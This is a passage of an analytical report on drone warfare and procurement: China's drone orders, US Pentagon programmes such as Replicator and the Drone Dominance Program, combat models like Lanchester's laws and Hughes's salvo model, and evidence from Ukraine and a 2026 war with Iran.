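Evidence of China's military drone orders is limited. Tollast writes that China's armed forces are aggressively adopting drones throughout their units and have reportedly ordered one million small drones for delivery by 2026. He relies on a December 2024 article on the website Defence Blog, and a reported order is weaker evidence than a delivery. China also displayed uncrewed combat jets and large underwater drones at a military parade in September 2025, which shows that it has such designs but not how many are in service.

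If the order for a million drones is real, it is far larger than NATO members' combined purchases of small multirotor drones through 2025, which Tollast puts in the tens of thousands. But Ukraine made about a million drones every three months in 2025, and Feldmann and Keselman think China could produce one billion a year, a thousand times the size of the order. Either China's armed forces want far fewer small drones in peacetime than industry could make, or they are relying on industry to make them once a war begins. In the second case, China's civilian capacity would matter only in a long war.

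China can refuse to sell drone parts to an opponent without converting any factories, and this could reduce the opponent's output faster than new Chinese production would increase China's own. Andrii Taganskyi of Odd Systems, a Ukrainian company that makes drone cameras, told ABC News that if China stopped supplying it, "we are blinded". But each new restriction gives customers a reason to find other suppliers, and 77 percent of the manufacturers in the Snake Island Institute's poll planned to phase out Chinese components. Tollast doubts that Chinese restrictions threaten Ukraine's use of drones in the near term and worries more about NATO countries, which would find it difficult to replace missing parts. Restrictions have tightened gradually over several years, giving Ukraine time to find intermediaries and build its own factories, but a country that lost its Chinese suppliers in the first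 week of a war would have only the parts it had in stock.

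## How has the Pentagon tried to build cheap drones in large numbers?

Since August 2023 the Pentagon has started a series of programmes to supply American forces with large numbers of cheap drones. The first, Replicator, aimed for thousands and had delivered hundreds two months before its deadline. A later one, the Drone Dominance Program, aims for more than 200,000. Manufacturers had delivered 13,440 drones under it by late August 2026, fewer than Ukraine makes in a day.

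### Replicator's goals and methods

Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, announced the Replicator initiative on 28 August 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025), she wanted to offset the Chinese military's advantage of "more ships, more missiles, more forces". The goal was to field "multiple thousands" of attritable (cheap enough to lose) autonomous systems in several domains, such as air and sea, within 18 to 24 months. The US military would then depend less on a few expensive platforms, and an enemy would have to use up costly interceptors on cheap targets.

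The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that Ukraine was using as many as 10,000 cheap drones a month, a rate at which even 5,000 would last only about two weeks. But most of Ukraine's drones were small and short-range, while Replicator had to provide drones for the Pacific, where distances are far greater.

Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, helped set the target number of drones. *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history by Hicks and Sherman, a former speechwriter, describes how Horowitz's team checked whether the armed services already had enough designs close to production. The team concluded that thousands of drones within two years would be ambitious but realistic.

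Replicator was neither a new office nor a new budget line. Senate appropriators had just objected to the Pentagon starting programmes between annual budgets, so Hicks left the buying to the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which helps the Pentagon buy commercial technology, coordinated the work. Its main contribution was to speed up approvals, which usually go roughly like this:

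1. A regional command, such as the one for the Indo-Pacific, states what it needs.
2. The Joint Staff, which serves the country's top military officers, confirms the need.
3. One of the services confirms that a particular system would meet it.
4. Officials look for money, a contract and a manufacturer with enough capacity.

Each office normally waits for a memo from the one before it, and agreeing on a need and choosing a system can take one to two years. For Replicator, the offices made these decisions together on a secure call, while other staff were already estimating prices and factory output. Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, less than three months after the steering group's first meeting, and the first deliveries followed in May 2024. She approved a second group that summer, with more emphasis on software that would let different kinds of drone communicate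 and work together.

The Pentagon kept most of the list of systems it chose secret, mainly to hide details from China. It confirmed AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, along with two aerial drones from Anduril and one from Performance Drone Works. It also reportedly chose an Anduril underwater vehicle.

Replicator cost about $1 billion over two years. The Congressional Research Service lists a request to move $300 million from other 2023 programmes, $200 million that Congress provided for 2024, and a $500 million request for 2025. At $500 million a year, the programme took about 0.06 percent of a defence budget of more than $800 billion, well below the figure of about 0.5 percent that Hicks once gave.

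Even that small budget could have bought a million FPV drones a year at Ukrainian prices. But a Switchblade costs roughly $100,000, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by a former Army aviation officer. At that price, the whole $1 billion would have bought only 10,000 Switchblades.

### What Replicator delivered

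The best public figure for deliveries comes from T.S. Allen, who directed the first phase of Replicator at DIU until early summer 2025. Allen said that the team had helped supply "hundreds of drones" and that there were "thousands more on contract", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative*. The Pentagon would not confirm either number.

The Congressional Research Service treats Replicator as having fallen short, since the goal was thousands of drones by summer 2025 and a former official had counted only hundreds. Hicks and Sherman accept the count but note that it dates from June, two months before the deadline. When they left office in January 2025, they believed Replicator was on track, and they say they don't know whether it met the goal by August or later.

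Deliveries could have surged late, but the surge would have had to be large. If "hundreds" means at most 999 drones over the 13 months from May 2024, deliveries averaged fewer than 80 a month. Reaching even 2,000 by the end of August 2025 would have taken at least 1,000 more in under three months, more than four times the earlier rate. Hicks and Sherman also mention a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Pentagon moved Replicator to another office partly because of delays. The Congressional Research Service is therefore more likely to be right about the deadline, though the thousands of drones on contract may well have arrived later.

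Late budgets are part of the explanation. When Congress fails to pass a budget on time, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which largely freezes spending at the previous year's amounts, line by line. Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late, and the military operated under a continuing resolution for all of 2025, for the first time. Hicks and Sherman had designed Replicator to work within the regular budget process, which then broke down for almost the whole project.

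Two officials who worked on Replicator gave Steckler a different explanation for the delays. Because the money came through the services, the services insisted on using their existing contracts, which were slower than the alternatives. A committee of officers from the services also chose the aircraft, and some of them may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. One office managed the Switchblade as an aircraft while another managed it as a munition. Steckler adds that American industry had little capacity to build such drones anyway. Late budgets could also have contributed, and no public evidence shows which problem caused the most delay.

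*Is Replicator Replicable?* (Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler, 2025), a Harvard student study based on 29 interviews, found similar obstacles. Moving money between programmes was difficult, some services resisted, and testing ranges and maintenance were problems. The study was more positive about the results, because DIU was still reporting in August 2025 that it was on track to deliver the planned number.

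Hicks and Sherman also credit Replicator for later spending. In July 2025 Congress passed a spending law with $16 billion for drones, counter-drone systems, cheap munitions and AI, and they estimate that $4 billion to $8 billion of it expanded the kinds of capability Replicator had bought. Replicator may have made that spending easier by showing that the services could buy such drones. But Congress already had a strong reason to spend the money because of the war in Ukraine.

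### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and LUCAS

In 2025, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new division of Special Operations Command, took over responsibility for Replicator's drones. Replicator's second phase aimed to defend bases against small drones. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave that work to another new body, Joint Interagency Task Force 401.

The quickest American success so far is LUCAS, the copy of Iran's Shahed. Steckler identifies its maker as SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps as few as 15 employees and no known venture capital. In summer 2025 the company won a contract worth only $30 million through a fund that Congress had set up to help the military buy new technology faster. By December, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had announced the deployment of a LUCAS squadron, the US military's first squadron of one-way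 attack drones. Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) includes a photograph of one of the squadron's drones taking off from a warship. LUCAS was flying in combat less than a year after the contract.

LUCAS shows that the Pentagon can buy a new weapon quickly when the design is simple and someone else has already proved it in war. It is much weaker evidence about mass production. If a LUCAS costs about as much as a Shahed, $35,000, $30 million would buy about 860. Russia makes that many long-range drones in less than three days, at the rate Ukrainian military intelligence estimates for October 2026. Steckler thinks it is unclear how far SpektreWorks could expand.

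### The Drone Dominance Program

The Drone Dominance Program, which began in 2025, buys much smaller drones, mainly FPVs. Military operators fly competing models in trials called Gauntlets, and the companies with the best scores receive orders. The Pentagon plans four main Gauntlets, with over $1 billion in contracts at stake, and wants more than 200,000 drones by 2027.

That is roughly $5,000 a drone, about ten times the price of a Ukrainian FPV. One manufacturer told Steckler that the ban on Chinese parts made building drones in the United States "literally 100 times more expensive". If that were true of whole drones, a $450 FPV would cost $45,000 and $1 billion would buy only about 22,000. The programme's own figures suggest a much smaller gap.

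The Pentagon held the first Gauntlet trial at Fort Benning, Georgia, in early 2026. The winner was the Shrike 10 Fiber, from the Ukrainian company SkyFall and its British partner Skycutter. It scored 99.3 points out of 100, over ten points more than the next drone. Its operator controls it through a fibre-optic cable, so it probably gained very little from AI.

Eleven companies won orders for 1,500 to 3,000 drones each, with half due in two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, checked the programme's public tracker on 25 August, more than five months after the trial. It showed 22,320 drones on order and 13,440 delivered, or 60 percent. Only three companies had finished:

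- Neros had delivered 2,400.
- Ukrainian Defense Drones had delivered 2,000.
- Griffon Aerospace had delivered 1,920.

The other eight had together delivered about 45 percent of their orders. Roblin thinks the most likely cause is a shortage of parts that meet American rules on origin, especially motors, batteries, chips and sensors.

The military had not formally accepted all of the 13,440 delivered drones. The tracker still listed all those from Ukrainian Defense Drones, Skycutter and ModalAI as awaiting inspection. Roblin suggests that inspectors may have found problems with the parts, or that the paperwork may have been slow. The number of drones in units with trained pilots might be even lower than the number accepted.

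*Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) puts orders from the first Gauntlet at about 30,000 drones, well above the tracker's 22,320. Part of the difference could be bonus orders, since the Pentagon ordered another 2,000 drones from Neros in August as a reward for finishing on time. The rest may be orders the Pentagon had planned but not yet placed.

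In the second Gauntlet, at Fort Carson in Colorado, operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models from 19 companies. One part of the trial tested long-distance strikes and the other tested close-quarters fighting. All 11 models in the long-distance part reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 percent of drones in the first Gauntlet had reached 10. The technology probably improved, because companies had several months to respond to the first results. But the two figures may not be comparable, because a model could count as reaching 15 kilometres if it did so once, even if it failed on other flights, and companies presumably entered their longer-range models in that part of the trial.

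Perennial Autonomy, a company linked to Eric Schmidt, won the long-distance part. Three weeks earlier, the tracker had shown no deliveries from Perennial under the first Gauntlet. Perennial had taken over another company's place in that competition, which may have confused the records. It had also delivered many drones to American units under other contracts. Still, a high score in a flying test doesn't show that a company can deliver on time.

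The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the second Gauntlet's winners. With the 30,000 from the first Gauntlet, that makes about 90,000, so it has to order more than 110,000 through the remaining trials to reach its goal. The schedule is also tight. The third Gauntlet should start about six months after the second, and the fourth should start about six months after the third ends, in late summer or autumn 2027. If companies then took as long to deliver as they did in 2026, many of the last drones would arrive in 2028.

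The Army has a larger goal. In November 2025, Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll said it would seek to buy at least a million drones within two to three years. Even over three years, that would average about 333,000 a year, more than six times the 50,000 that Scharre reported the Army acquiring.

### The 25,000 systems sent to Central Command

In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 "unmanned systems and counter-drone capabilities" to Central Command that year, at a cost of about $782 million. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) gives the breakdown:

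| Type of system | Number delivered | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-drone systems | Over 24,000 | 94% |
| One-way attack drones | Over 1,300 | 5% |
| Surface and underwater drones | Over 100 | Less than 1% |

Treating the total as a count of attack drones would overstate their number almost twentyfold. The announcement did not specify how many of the counter-drone systems were interceptor drones rather than jammers, sensors or other equipment. Only the interceptors would count as drones in Ukraine's national total, so the two countries' figures aren't comparable without that breakdown.

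The mix makes sense for Central Command, because Iranian drones have been attacking its bases. But we can infer little from it about American capacity to mass-produce attack drones. According to the Ukrainian estimate for October, Russia makes 1,300 long-range drones in about four days. The American deliveries went to one regional command, so the national total must be higher.

The following figures show how far apart goals, orders and deliveries were for American attack drones in 2025 and 2026.

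| Programme | Goal | Orders | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator's first phase, including sea drones | Multiple thousands by August 2025 | Thousands still on contract in June 2025 | Hundreds by June 2025 |
| First Gauntlet | All orders within 4.5 months | 22,320 by 25 August 2026 | 13,440 by 25 August 2026 |
| Second Gauntlet | No separate goal | About 60,000 planned | No public figure |
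| Drone Dominance Program as a whole | Over 200,000 by 2027 | About 90,000 placed or planned | At least 13,440 |
| Army | At least 1 million within two to three years of November 2025 | No public total | No public total |

### Annual budgets and one-time money

American spending on drones has grown a great deal since Replicator. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summarises a bill for the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026. The committee's proposal, which Congress may change, would provide $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, about 12 times Replicator's yearly cost. That includes an additional $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and $2 billion for the counter-drone task force. The $6.2 billion is still only 0.6 percent of the bill's total of nearly $1.1 trillion, which also includes $11.1 billion to buy, modify and maintain F-35 fighters.

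The committee and the administration disagree about how to pay for new weapons. The administration asked for much of its defence increase as one-time money, outside the annual budget. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee objects that companies won't invest in factories unless they expect orders every year. It also reports that almost a year after the July 2025 law, the Pentagon had committed only half of that law's one-time money to contracts.

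This argument is strong for drone parts, because a company that builds a motor factory needs years of orders to recover the cost, and a single large purchase doesn't guarantee them. The committee also has an interest in the argument, since its influence comes from annual budgets. One-time money can be available even when the annual budget is late, which could have helped Replicator.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

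Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it would have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities". Services such as the Army and Navy normally buy equipment and train people, while combatant commands use both in operations. The new command would take on parts of both roles for drones and robots across the military.

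Hegseth also wants to move decisions and money closer to front-line units and have soldiers work directly with engineers so they can change designs quickly. Ukraine already does something similar through its online marketplace and its rankings of drones by combat results. Hegseth argued that the important thing is a system that can adapt, saying, "Ukraine's lesson is not that one type of drone wins wars." This view is closer to Horowitz's emphasis on organisation than to the idea that military power depends on the number of drones.

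The command does not exist yet. A temporary team, Project Agincourt, has a year to prepare it under Owen West, who previously ran DIU, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. Hegseth named the project after the 1415 battle in which English archers with cheap longbows defeated a larger French army in armour.

A memo of 30 November set the main deadlines, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*:

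- **4 December 2026:** send instructions to the armed forces and direct the services on creating careers in robotics.
- **31 December 2026:** consult Congress about the command's powers over purchasing and other matters.
- **7 January 2027:** send the president a nominee for commander.
- **1 October 2027:** reach initial operational capability, the point at which the command can begin some of its work.

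Creating a new combatant command with these powers requires legislation. If Congress doesn't act, the memo would have Hegseth delegate powers he already has. That might be enough to start a headquarters, but a later defence secretary could withdraw the powers just as easily.

The plan reverses a central choice in Replicator, which was to leave purchasing with the services. Hicks made that choice partly because of an earlier central task force, which Robert Gates, defence secretary from 2006 to 2011, used to rush surveillance equipment to Iraq and Afghanistan. Hicks and Sherman think the task force met the immediate need but did little to change how the services bought things in the long run. Replicator's troubles are evidence against leaving purchasing with the services, because their contracts and divided responsibilities slowed the programme down.

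A single office doesn't guarantee speed either. Steckler points to the F-35, which has had a joint programme office with authority across three services since 2001 but has run more than a decade late, with $250 billion in added costs. Cheap drones should be easier to manage than a fighter jet, because a bad model costs little to abandon. The new command would probably help most with problems that cross service boundaries, such as buying drones that can work together, but reorganising procurement can't by itself increase the supply of motors and batteries.

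### What slows adoption

Steckler groups the obstacles to military AI under eight headings: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. The study uses drones as its main example and draws on interviews, past programmes and Steckler's own service. It doesn't estimate how many months each obstacle adds, so it is more useful for explaining how delays happen than for ranking their causes.

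Each failed or overpriced programme tends to produce new purchasing rules, and officials learn that following them is safer than buying quickly. The Pentagon has recently abolished its slow formal process for approving requirements and put related programmes under single managers, which should prevent a repeat of the Switchblade's split between two offices. But companies also learned from the old process what the military needed. Steckler warns that without minimum standards, companies may not know what to build, and the services may buy drones that can't work together. The Pentagon also cut about 8 percent of its civilian workforce in 2025, leaving fewer people to do the work.

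Purchasing no longer appears to be the slowest step for small drones. The Pentagon named the second Gauntlet's winners within weeks of the trial, while most of the first Gauntlet's winners were still trying to fill their orders.

American law requires realistic field tests before a weapon enters service, and these can take years. The Navy awarded Northrop Grumman the contract for the Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in 2012. It first flew a year later, but the Navy could not use it in operations until 2019 and decided to retire it in 2024. Ukraine, by contrast, has cut its approval time for drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that when a new drone fails, "we simply stop using it."

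This works for a $500 drone with a pilot but would be reckless for an expensive aircraft that selects its own targets. Even for simpler weapons, too little testing can waste money. The Switchblade struggled in Ukraine partly because its early tests had not prepared it for Russian jamming. Steckler therefore wants more testing capacity, with simpler tests for cheap drones, and criticises a May 2025 order that cut the Pentagon testing office's staff by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent.

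A force with hundreds of thousands of drones needs many pilots, mechanics and planners. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and soldiers there told Steckler that an FPV pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective. The US Army's new course for small attack drones lasts three weeks and runs six times a year. Each session would need more than 8,000 students to match Ukraine's total. The Marines also run courses of two to fifteen days. The United States needs fewer pilots in peacetime than Ukraine does at war, but it could not train that many quickly if a war began.

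Better terminal guidance might reduce the training pilots need, but they would still have to launch the drone, find the target and avoid friendly aircraft. Steckler also thinks the Army undervalues its drone operators, who are enlisted soldiers, earn less than helicopter pilots and have to do routine chores. The robotics careers planned under Project Agincourt could help if they come with better pay and prospects.

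On tolerance of risk, Steckler's best example is the Army's attempt to pair Apache helicopters with the Shadow, a reconnaissance drone. A unit in Iraq had tried a similar pairing with other drones in 2006, adjusting its methods as it went, and its commander said mission success rose from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. When the Army adopted the idea more widely from 2014, it used the ageing Shadow, which took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that an Apache could handle. Some units left their Shadows at home when they went to war.

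The Army kept the arrangement until 2025 anyway. It named Steckler's squadron the best aviation battalion of 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. Officers could earn promotion by making a bad idea appear to work, and had no good way to tell their superiors that it didn't. If these habits persist, the Army could buy a million drones and still use the wrong ones. Steckler proposes anonymous reporting of failed equipment, and promotion rules that reward officers for experimenting even when some experiments fail.

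A major war would remove some of these obstacles. Steckler expects Congress to approve money faster and commanders to accept more risk, as Ukraine's leaders did after first dismissing FPV drones. But American workers would still cost roughly ten times as much as Ukrainian ones, and factories for missing parts would still take years to build. Rushing production can also make weapons less reliable. In the Second World War, the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and lost more of them to engine problems than to enemy fire.

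## Does the side with more cheap drones win?

Cheap drones help whoever has more of them, but neither of the large wars of 2026 shows a side winning because it has more. Ukraine and Russia each make several million drones a year, and the front line hardly moves. Iran launched thousands of drones in its war with the United States and kept hitting back for 39 days, but it could not stop the bombing. Military theorists have modelled the value of numbers for over a century, and their models partly explain these results.

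### Lanchester's laws

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published two models of combat. His linear law describes fighting with spears or swords, where each soldier can face only one opponent at a time. If 200 soldiers fight 100 equally good ones, both sides lose soldiers at the same rate and the larger force ends with 100 survivors. A force half the size can match the larger one if its soldiers are twice as good.

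His square law describes aimed fire from a distance, where everyone can shoot at once and several people can shoot at the same target. Suppose Red has A soldiers who each disable α opponents an hour, and Blue has B soldiers who each disable β. Then:

- Red loses βB soldiers an hour.
- Blue loses αA soldiers an hour.

Under these rules αA² − βB² stays constant throughout the battle, so Red wins if αA² is larger than βB². If 200 soldiers fight 100 equally good ones, the larger force now ends with √(200² − 100²), or about 173 survivors. The smaller force would have to be four times as effective per soldier to draw.

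Lanchester's square law, which would favour a country with huge drone factories, doesn't fit one-way drones. Numbers have a squared effect in the law because surviving soldiers keep shooting, while a one-way drone destroys itself on its first attack. If Ukraine launches twice as many FPV drones with the same hit rate, it gets twice as many hits, not four times as many. The law fits drone crews better, since they live to launch again. When one side's drones kill the other's pilots, the other side's attack the next day is weaker, which is the kind of feedback Lanchester described.

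### Hughes's salvo model

Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain, developed a model for warships that fire missiles at each other. If A attacking ships each fire α accurate missiles, B defending ships each shoot down z of them, and disabling a ship takes x hits, the defender loses (αA − zB) / x ships, or none if the result is negative. The model treats a battle as a series of pulses. U.S. Naval Institute's *Punching Combat's Equations* (1991) contrasts this with the continuous attrition Lanchester assumed.

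*Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) argues that drones belong in Hughes's model because they guide themselves or receive guidance after launch, do concentrated damage and can be shot down on the way. This is clearly right for a mass attack by long-range drones. FPV drones usually attack one or two at a time, so along the front, simply multiplying launches by hit rate works about as well as Hughes's model.

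Suppose 100 drones attack a site with 80 interceptors, each with a 90 percent chance of stopping one drone. If each interceptor targets a different drone, they stop 72 on average and 28 get through. Those 28 include 20 drones that no interceptor targets and eight whose interceptors miss. The result would typically vary by chance by about three drones in either direction.

| Change to the example | Drones | Interceptors | Drones that get through |
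|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 28 |
| Fewer drones | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| Twice as many drones | 200 | 80 | 128 |
| More interceptors | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Interceptors that never miss | 100 | 80 | 20 |

Against 80 interceptors, increasing the attack by 25 percent, from 80 drones to 100, more than triples the number that get through, because every extra drone arrives once the interceptors run out. This is the best theoretical argument for mass production. It applies to both sides, because 20 more interceptors help the defender more than making the existing 80 perfect.

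Decoys also affect how many armed drones get through. Suppose 40 of the 100 drones are unarmed, about the share estimated earlier for Russia's long-range drones. If the defenders can't tell which drones are decoys, 28 drones still get through, about 17 of them armed. If the defenders can tell, they have 80 interceptors for 60 armed drones, enough to fire twice at some of them, and fewer than five get through. Software that recognised decoys would help this defender at least as much as another 20 interceptors.

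In *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, Hughes (1995) found that numerical superiority was the most consistently useful advantage. A fleet with twice as many ships can draw against one whose ships each have twice the striking power, defensive power and staying power. But Hughes was counting ships, which survive, defend themselves and fire again, while drones correspond to the missiles. His result therefore supports having many dispersed launch crews more than it supports having many drones, and Davis uses the model mainly to argue for dispersal.

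Using more drones can also make up for a lack of AI guidance. Davis calculates that an FPV pilot can attack an approaching tank six times before the tank gets close enough to fire back. If each drone without AI guidance has a 20 percent chance of hitting, six attacks have a 74 percent chance of at least one hit. A single AI-guided drone would have a slightly higher chance if it achieved the 80 percent hit rate that companies report.

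### What it costs to stop a drone

The cost-exchange ratio, which divides the defender's spending by the attacker's, depends heavily on the choice of interceptor.

| Interceptor and price | Drone and price | Ratio with one interceptor per drone |
|---|---|---|
| SM-3, over $15 million | Houthi drone, $2,000 to $20,000 | 750 to 7,500 or more |
| Naval air-defence missile, $2 million | Houthi drone, $20,000 to $50,000 | 40 to 100 |
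| Ukrainian interceptor drone, under $2,000 | Shahed-type drone, about $35,000 | Under 0.06 |

Davis's SM-3 comparison is misleading because the SM-3 hits ballistic missiles above the atmosphere and is useless against a low-flying drone. The second row uses Horowitz's prices for the fighting in the Red Sea and is more realistic. The last row shows that interceptors can now cost much less than the drones they stop. Even if a Ukrainian interceptor hit only half the time, the defender would use two on average, spending about $4,000 to stop a $35,000 Shahed.

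In the example above, 100 Shahed-type drones would cost $3.5 million. Eighty interceptors would cost $160 million at $2 million each, or $160,000 at $2,000 each. If both kinds stopped 90 percent of the drones they engaged, 28 drones would get through either way. The cost ratio affects how long each side can afford to continue, but it doesn't measure how much damage an attack does.

The defender also has to consider the damage the drone would do. A $2 million missile with a 90 percent chance of stopping the drone is worth firing if the drone would otherwise do more than about $2.2 million in damage, as it easily could by hitting a warship or refinery. But factories make expensive missiles slowly, so a defender can run out of them long before it runs out of money.

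A campaign can also fail economically even when the defence works well. Davis estimates that the United States spent $5 billion in one year fighting the Houthis without measurably reducing the $200 billion that their attacks added to world shipping costs. He cites a UN estimate that the Houthis were collecting $180 million a month in "protection fees" from shipping. That would pay for 9,000 drones a month at $20,000 each, so cost alone would not have stopped them.

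### Casualties and territory in Ukraine

Drones cause most of the casualties in Ukraine. *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (Rushton, 2026) reports that Ukraine's General Staff counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded in September 2026 and attributed 32,739 of them, about 70 percent, to drones. If Ukraine is making 7 million drones a year, the 302,000 casualties in the headline work out at one for roughly every 19 drones, although many of those drones scouted, hit vehicles or attacked targets inside Russia.

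The defence ministry says it has video of every one of the 302,000. Units earn points for verified strikes, which gives them a reason to film everything and perhaps to exaggerate how badly they wounded someone. But Russian sources also describe drones as very dangerous. CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones* (2026) cites Russian military bloggers who estimated that soldiers reaching certain parts of the front survived for 20 to 35 minutes on average. That can't be typical of the whole front, because Russia couldn't sustain such losses.

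*Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports a higher estimate from Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister. His estimate is for strikes, not casualties, and it is compatible with the 70 percent figure because one shell or bomb can injure several people.

Drones have also changed how both armies attack. According to Rushton, the zone where drones can readily find and hit people reaches 20 kilometres, and Russia has largely stopped using tanks and other heavy equipment in assaults. Davis argues that an army needs to concentrate troops to take ground, but concentrated troops attract drones. An attacking force has to approach in small groups, come together briefly, and spread out again before the drones arrive.

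This makes it very hard to take and keep ground. Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026) gives an estimate by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) that Russia took 140 square kilometres in October 2026 and lost 167. It was Russia's second monthly net loss in a row. Near Dobropillia, in the Donetsk region, Russian forces had made about 30 assaults a day since August. NV's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026) describes small groups getting through Ukrainian lines there without gaining lasting control, as Davis's account would predict.

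Observers disagree about who gained ground in November:

- ISW's figures gave Russia a net gain of just under 20 square kilometres, according to Smart and Pfarrer (2026), in *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*.
- Kostenko (2026), in *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*, reports a net Russian loss, with Ukraine retaking 88 square kilometres.
- Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, counted six consecutive weeks of net Russian losses up to 30 November.

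Ukraine covers about 600,000 square kilometres, so even 88 square kilometres is only 0.015 percent of the country. A change this small can be a gain on one tracker and a loss on another, because the trackers draw the front line differently.

Casualties may matter more than territory. Ukraine put Russian losses at 54,400 in October and 68,104 in November, both records. Smart and Pfarrer cite an estimate that Russia was recruiting about 29,000 soldiers a month. If these figures are roughly right, Russia can't continue at this rate indefinitely, even though some of the wounded will return. But Russian drones also cause most of Ukraine's casualties, and we can't tell which army is wearing out faster without comparable figures for Ukrainian losses.

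The war is a poor test of whether the side with more drones wins because, by Ukraine's estimates of FPV output, neither side has many more than the other. A stalemate is roughly what we would expect from two armies with similar numbers of drones, and it doesn't show what would happen to an army with few.

On 13 November 2026, Russia attacked under fog towards the cities of Kramatorsk and Sloviansk. Ukraine's drone forces reported hitting 437 Russian soldiers that day, down from 688 the day before (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine’s drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*). The number fell by 36 percent even though an assault should have exposed more targets than usual. One day is little evidence, but the drop suggests that attacks are much safer when drones can't see.

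### Jamming, fibre-optic cable and interceptor drones

Countermeasures have repeatedly reduced the value of drones already in stock. Davis estimates that each side often adapts to the other's innovations in less than 12 weeks. Jamming was the main defence against radio-controlled drones. Both sides responded by changing frequencies, flying larger drones that relay the signal close to the target, adding terminal guidance and using fibre-optic cable.

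Drones controlled by fibre-optic cable had their clearest effect in early 2025, when they helped Russia drive Ukrainian troops out of the Kursk region. Russia had an advantage there because Ukraine could not jam these drones, and a count of all drones would not have shown that advantage.

Troops can still stop a fibre-optic drone physically, by hanging nets over roads or firing shotguns, and they can attack its pilot, who has to work fairly close to the front. They also carry pocket detectors that beep when a drone is near, but detectors that rely on radio signals can't pick up a drone controlled by cable.

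Interceptor drones have mainly changed defence against reconnaissance drones and long-range attacks. Some ram their targets from above, where most drones have no camera. Reconnaissance drones are especially good targets because shooting one down also protects people from the weapons it would have guided. Interceptors are now cheap enough that a defender can try to match a large attack in numbers, which was impossible with Patriot missiles. Russia's switch to faster, jet-powered drones is probably in part a response to these interceptors.

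Better technology does not always raise total damage. Ukraine's drones caused almost 34,000 Russian casualties in March 2026, the highest monthly figure Rushton reports, and slightly fewer in September, even though AI-guided strikes had reportedly increased tenfold since January. AI-guided strikes may have replaced manual ones, or Russian troops may have got better at hiding and exposed themselves less. Total Russian losses then rose sharply in October and November, so this plateau may not have lasted.

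### The 2026 war with Iran

The war with Iran lasted from 28 February to 8 April. Scharre gives the totals in *Losing the War of the Future*:

| Measure | Total over 39 days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| American strikes | Over 13,000 | 333 |
| Iranian drones launched | Over 4,400 | 113 |
| Iranian missiles launched | Over 2,200 | 56 |

The United States struck mostly with traditional airpower, although it also used LUCAS, its copy of the Shahed drone. It used AI to help choose targets. Iranian attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, hit several radars and killed seven American service members.

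Scharre's totals are for drones launched, and the number that got through depends on the interception rate. About 440 drones reached their targets if the defenders stopped 90 percent, and about 130 if they stopped 97 percent. A defender with a high interception rate can therefore still suffer considerable damage if the attack is large enough. The damaged radars also matter for the salvo model, because a defender that loses radars stops fewer drones in the next attack.

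At $35,000 each, 4,400 drones would cost $154 million. Stopping each drone with one $2 million missile would cost $8.8 billion, although the actual cost was probably lower because some defenders used cheaper weapons. The casualty and damage figures don't separate the drones from Iran's missiles, which carry much larger warheads and cost much more, so we can't say how much harm the drones caused.

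Neither side got what it wanted from the exchange. Iran could not stop the American strikes or contest American control of the air. But in June, more than two months after the fighting stopped, its government was still in power and still controlled shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Scharre concluded that the United States had not achieved its objectives, despite being far stronger by every usual measure.

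This supports the limited claim that cheap drones can help a weaker country keep fighting after it has lost control of the air. It doesn't show that they won Iran anything, since missiles also kept pressure on American bases, and a government can survive bombing for reasons largely unrelated to its weapons. The war is also weak evidence about manufacturing capacity, because 4,400 drones are less than two weeks of Russia's long-range output at October's rate, and Iran could have taken all of them from stock.

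### The case that drones are an evolution

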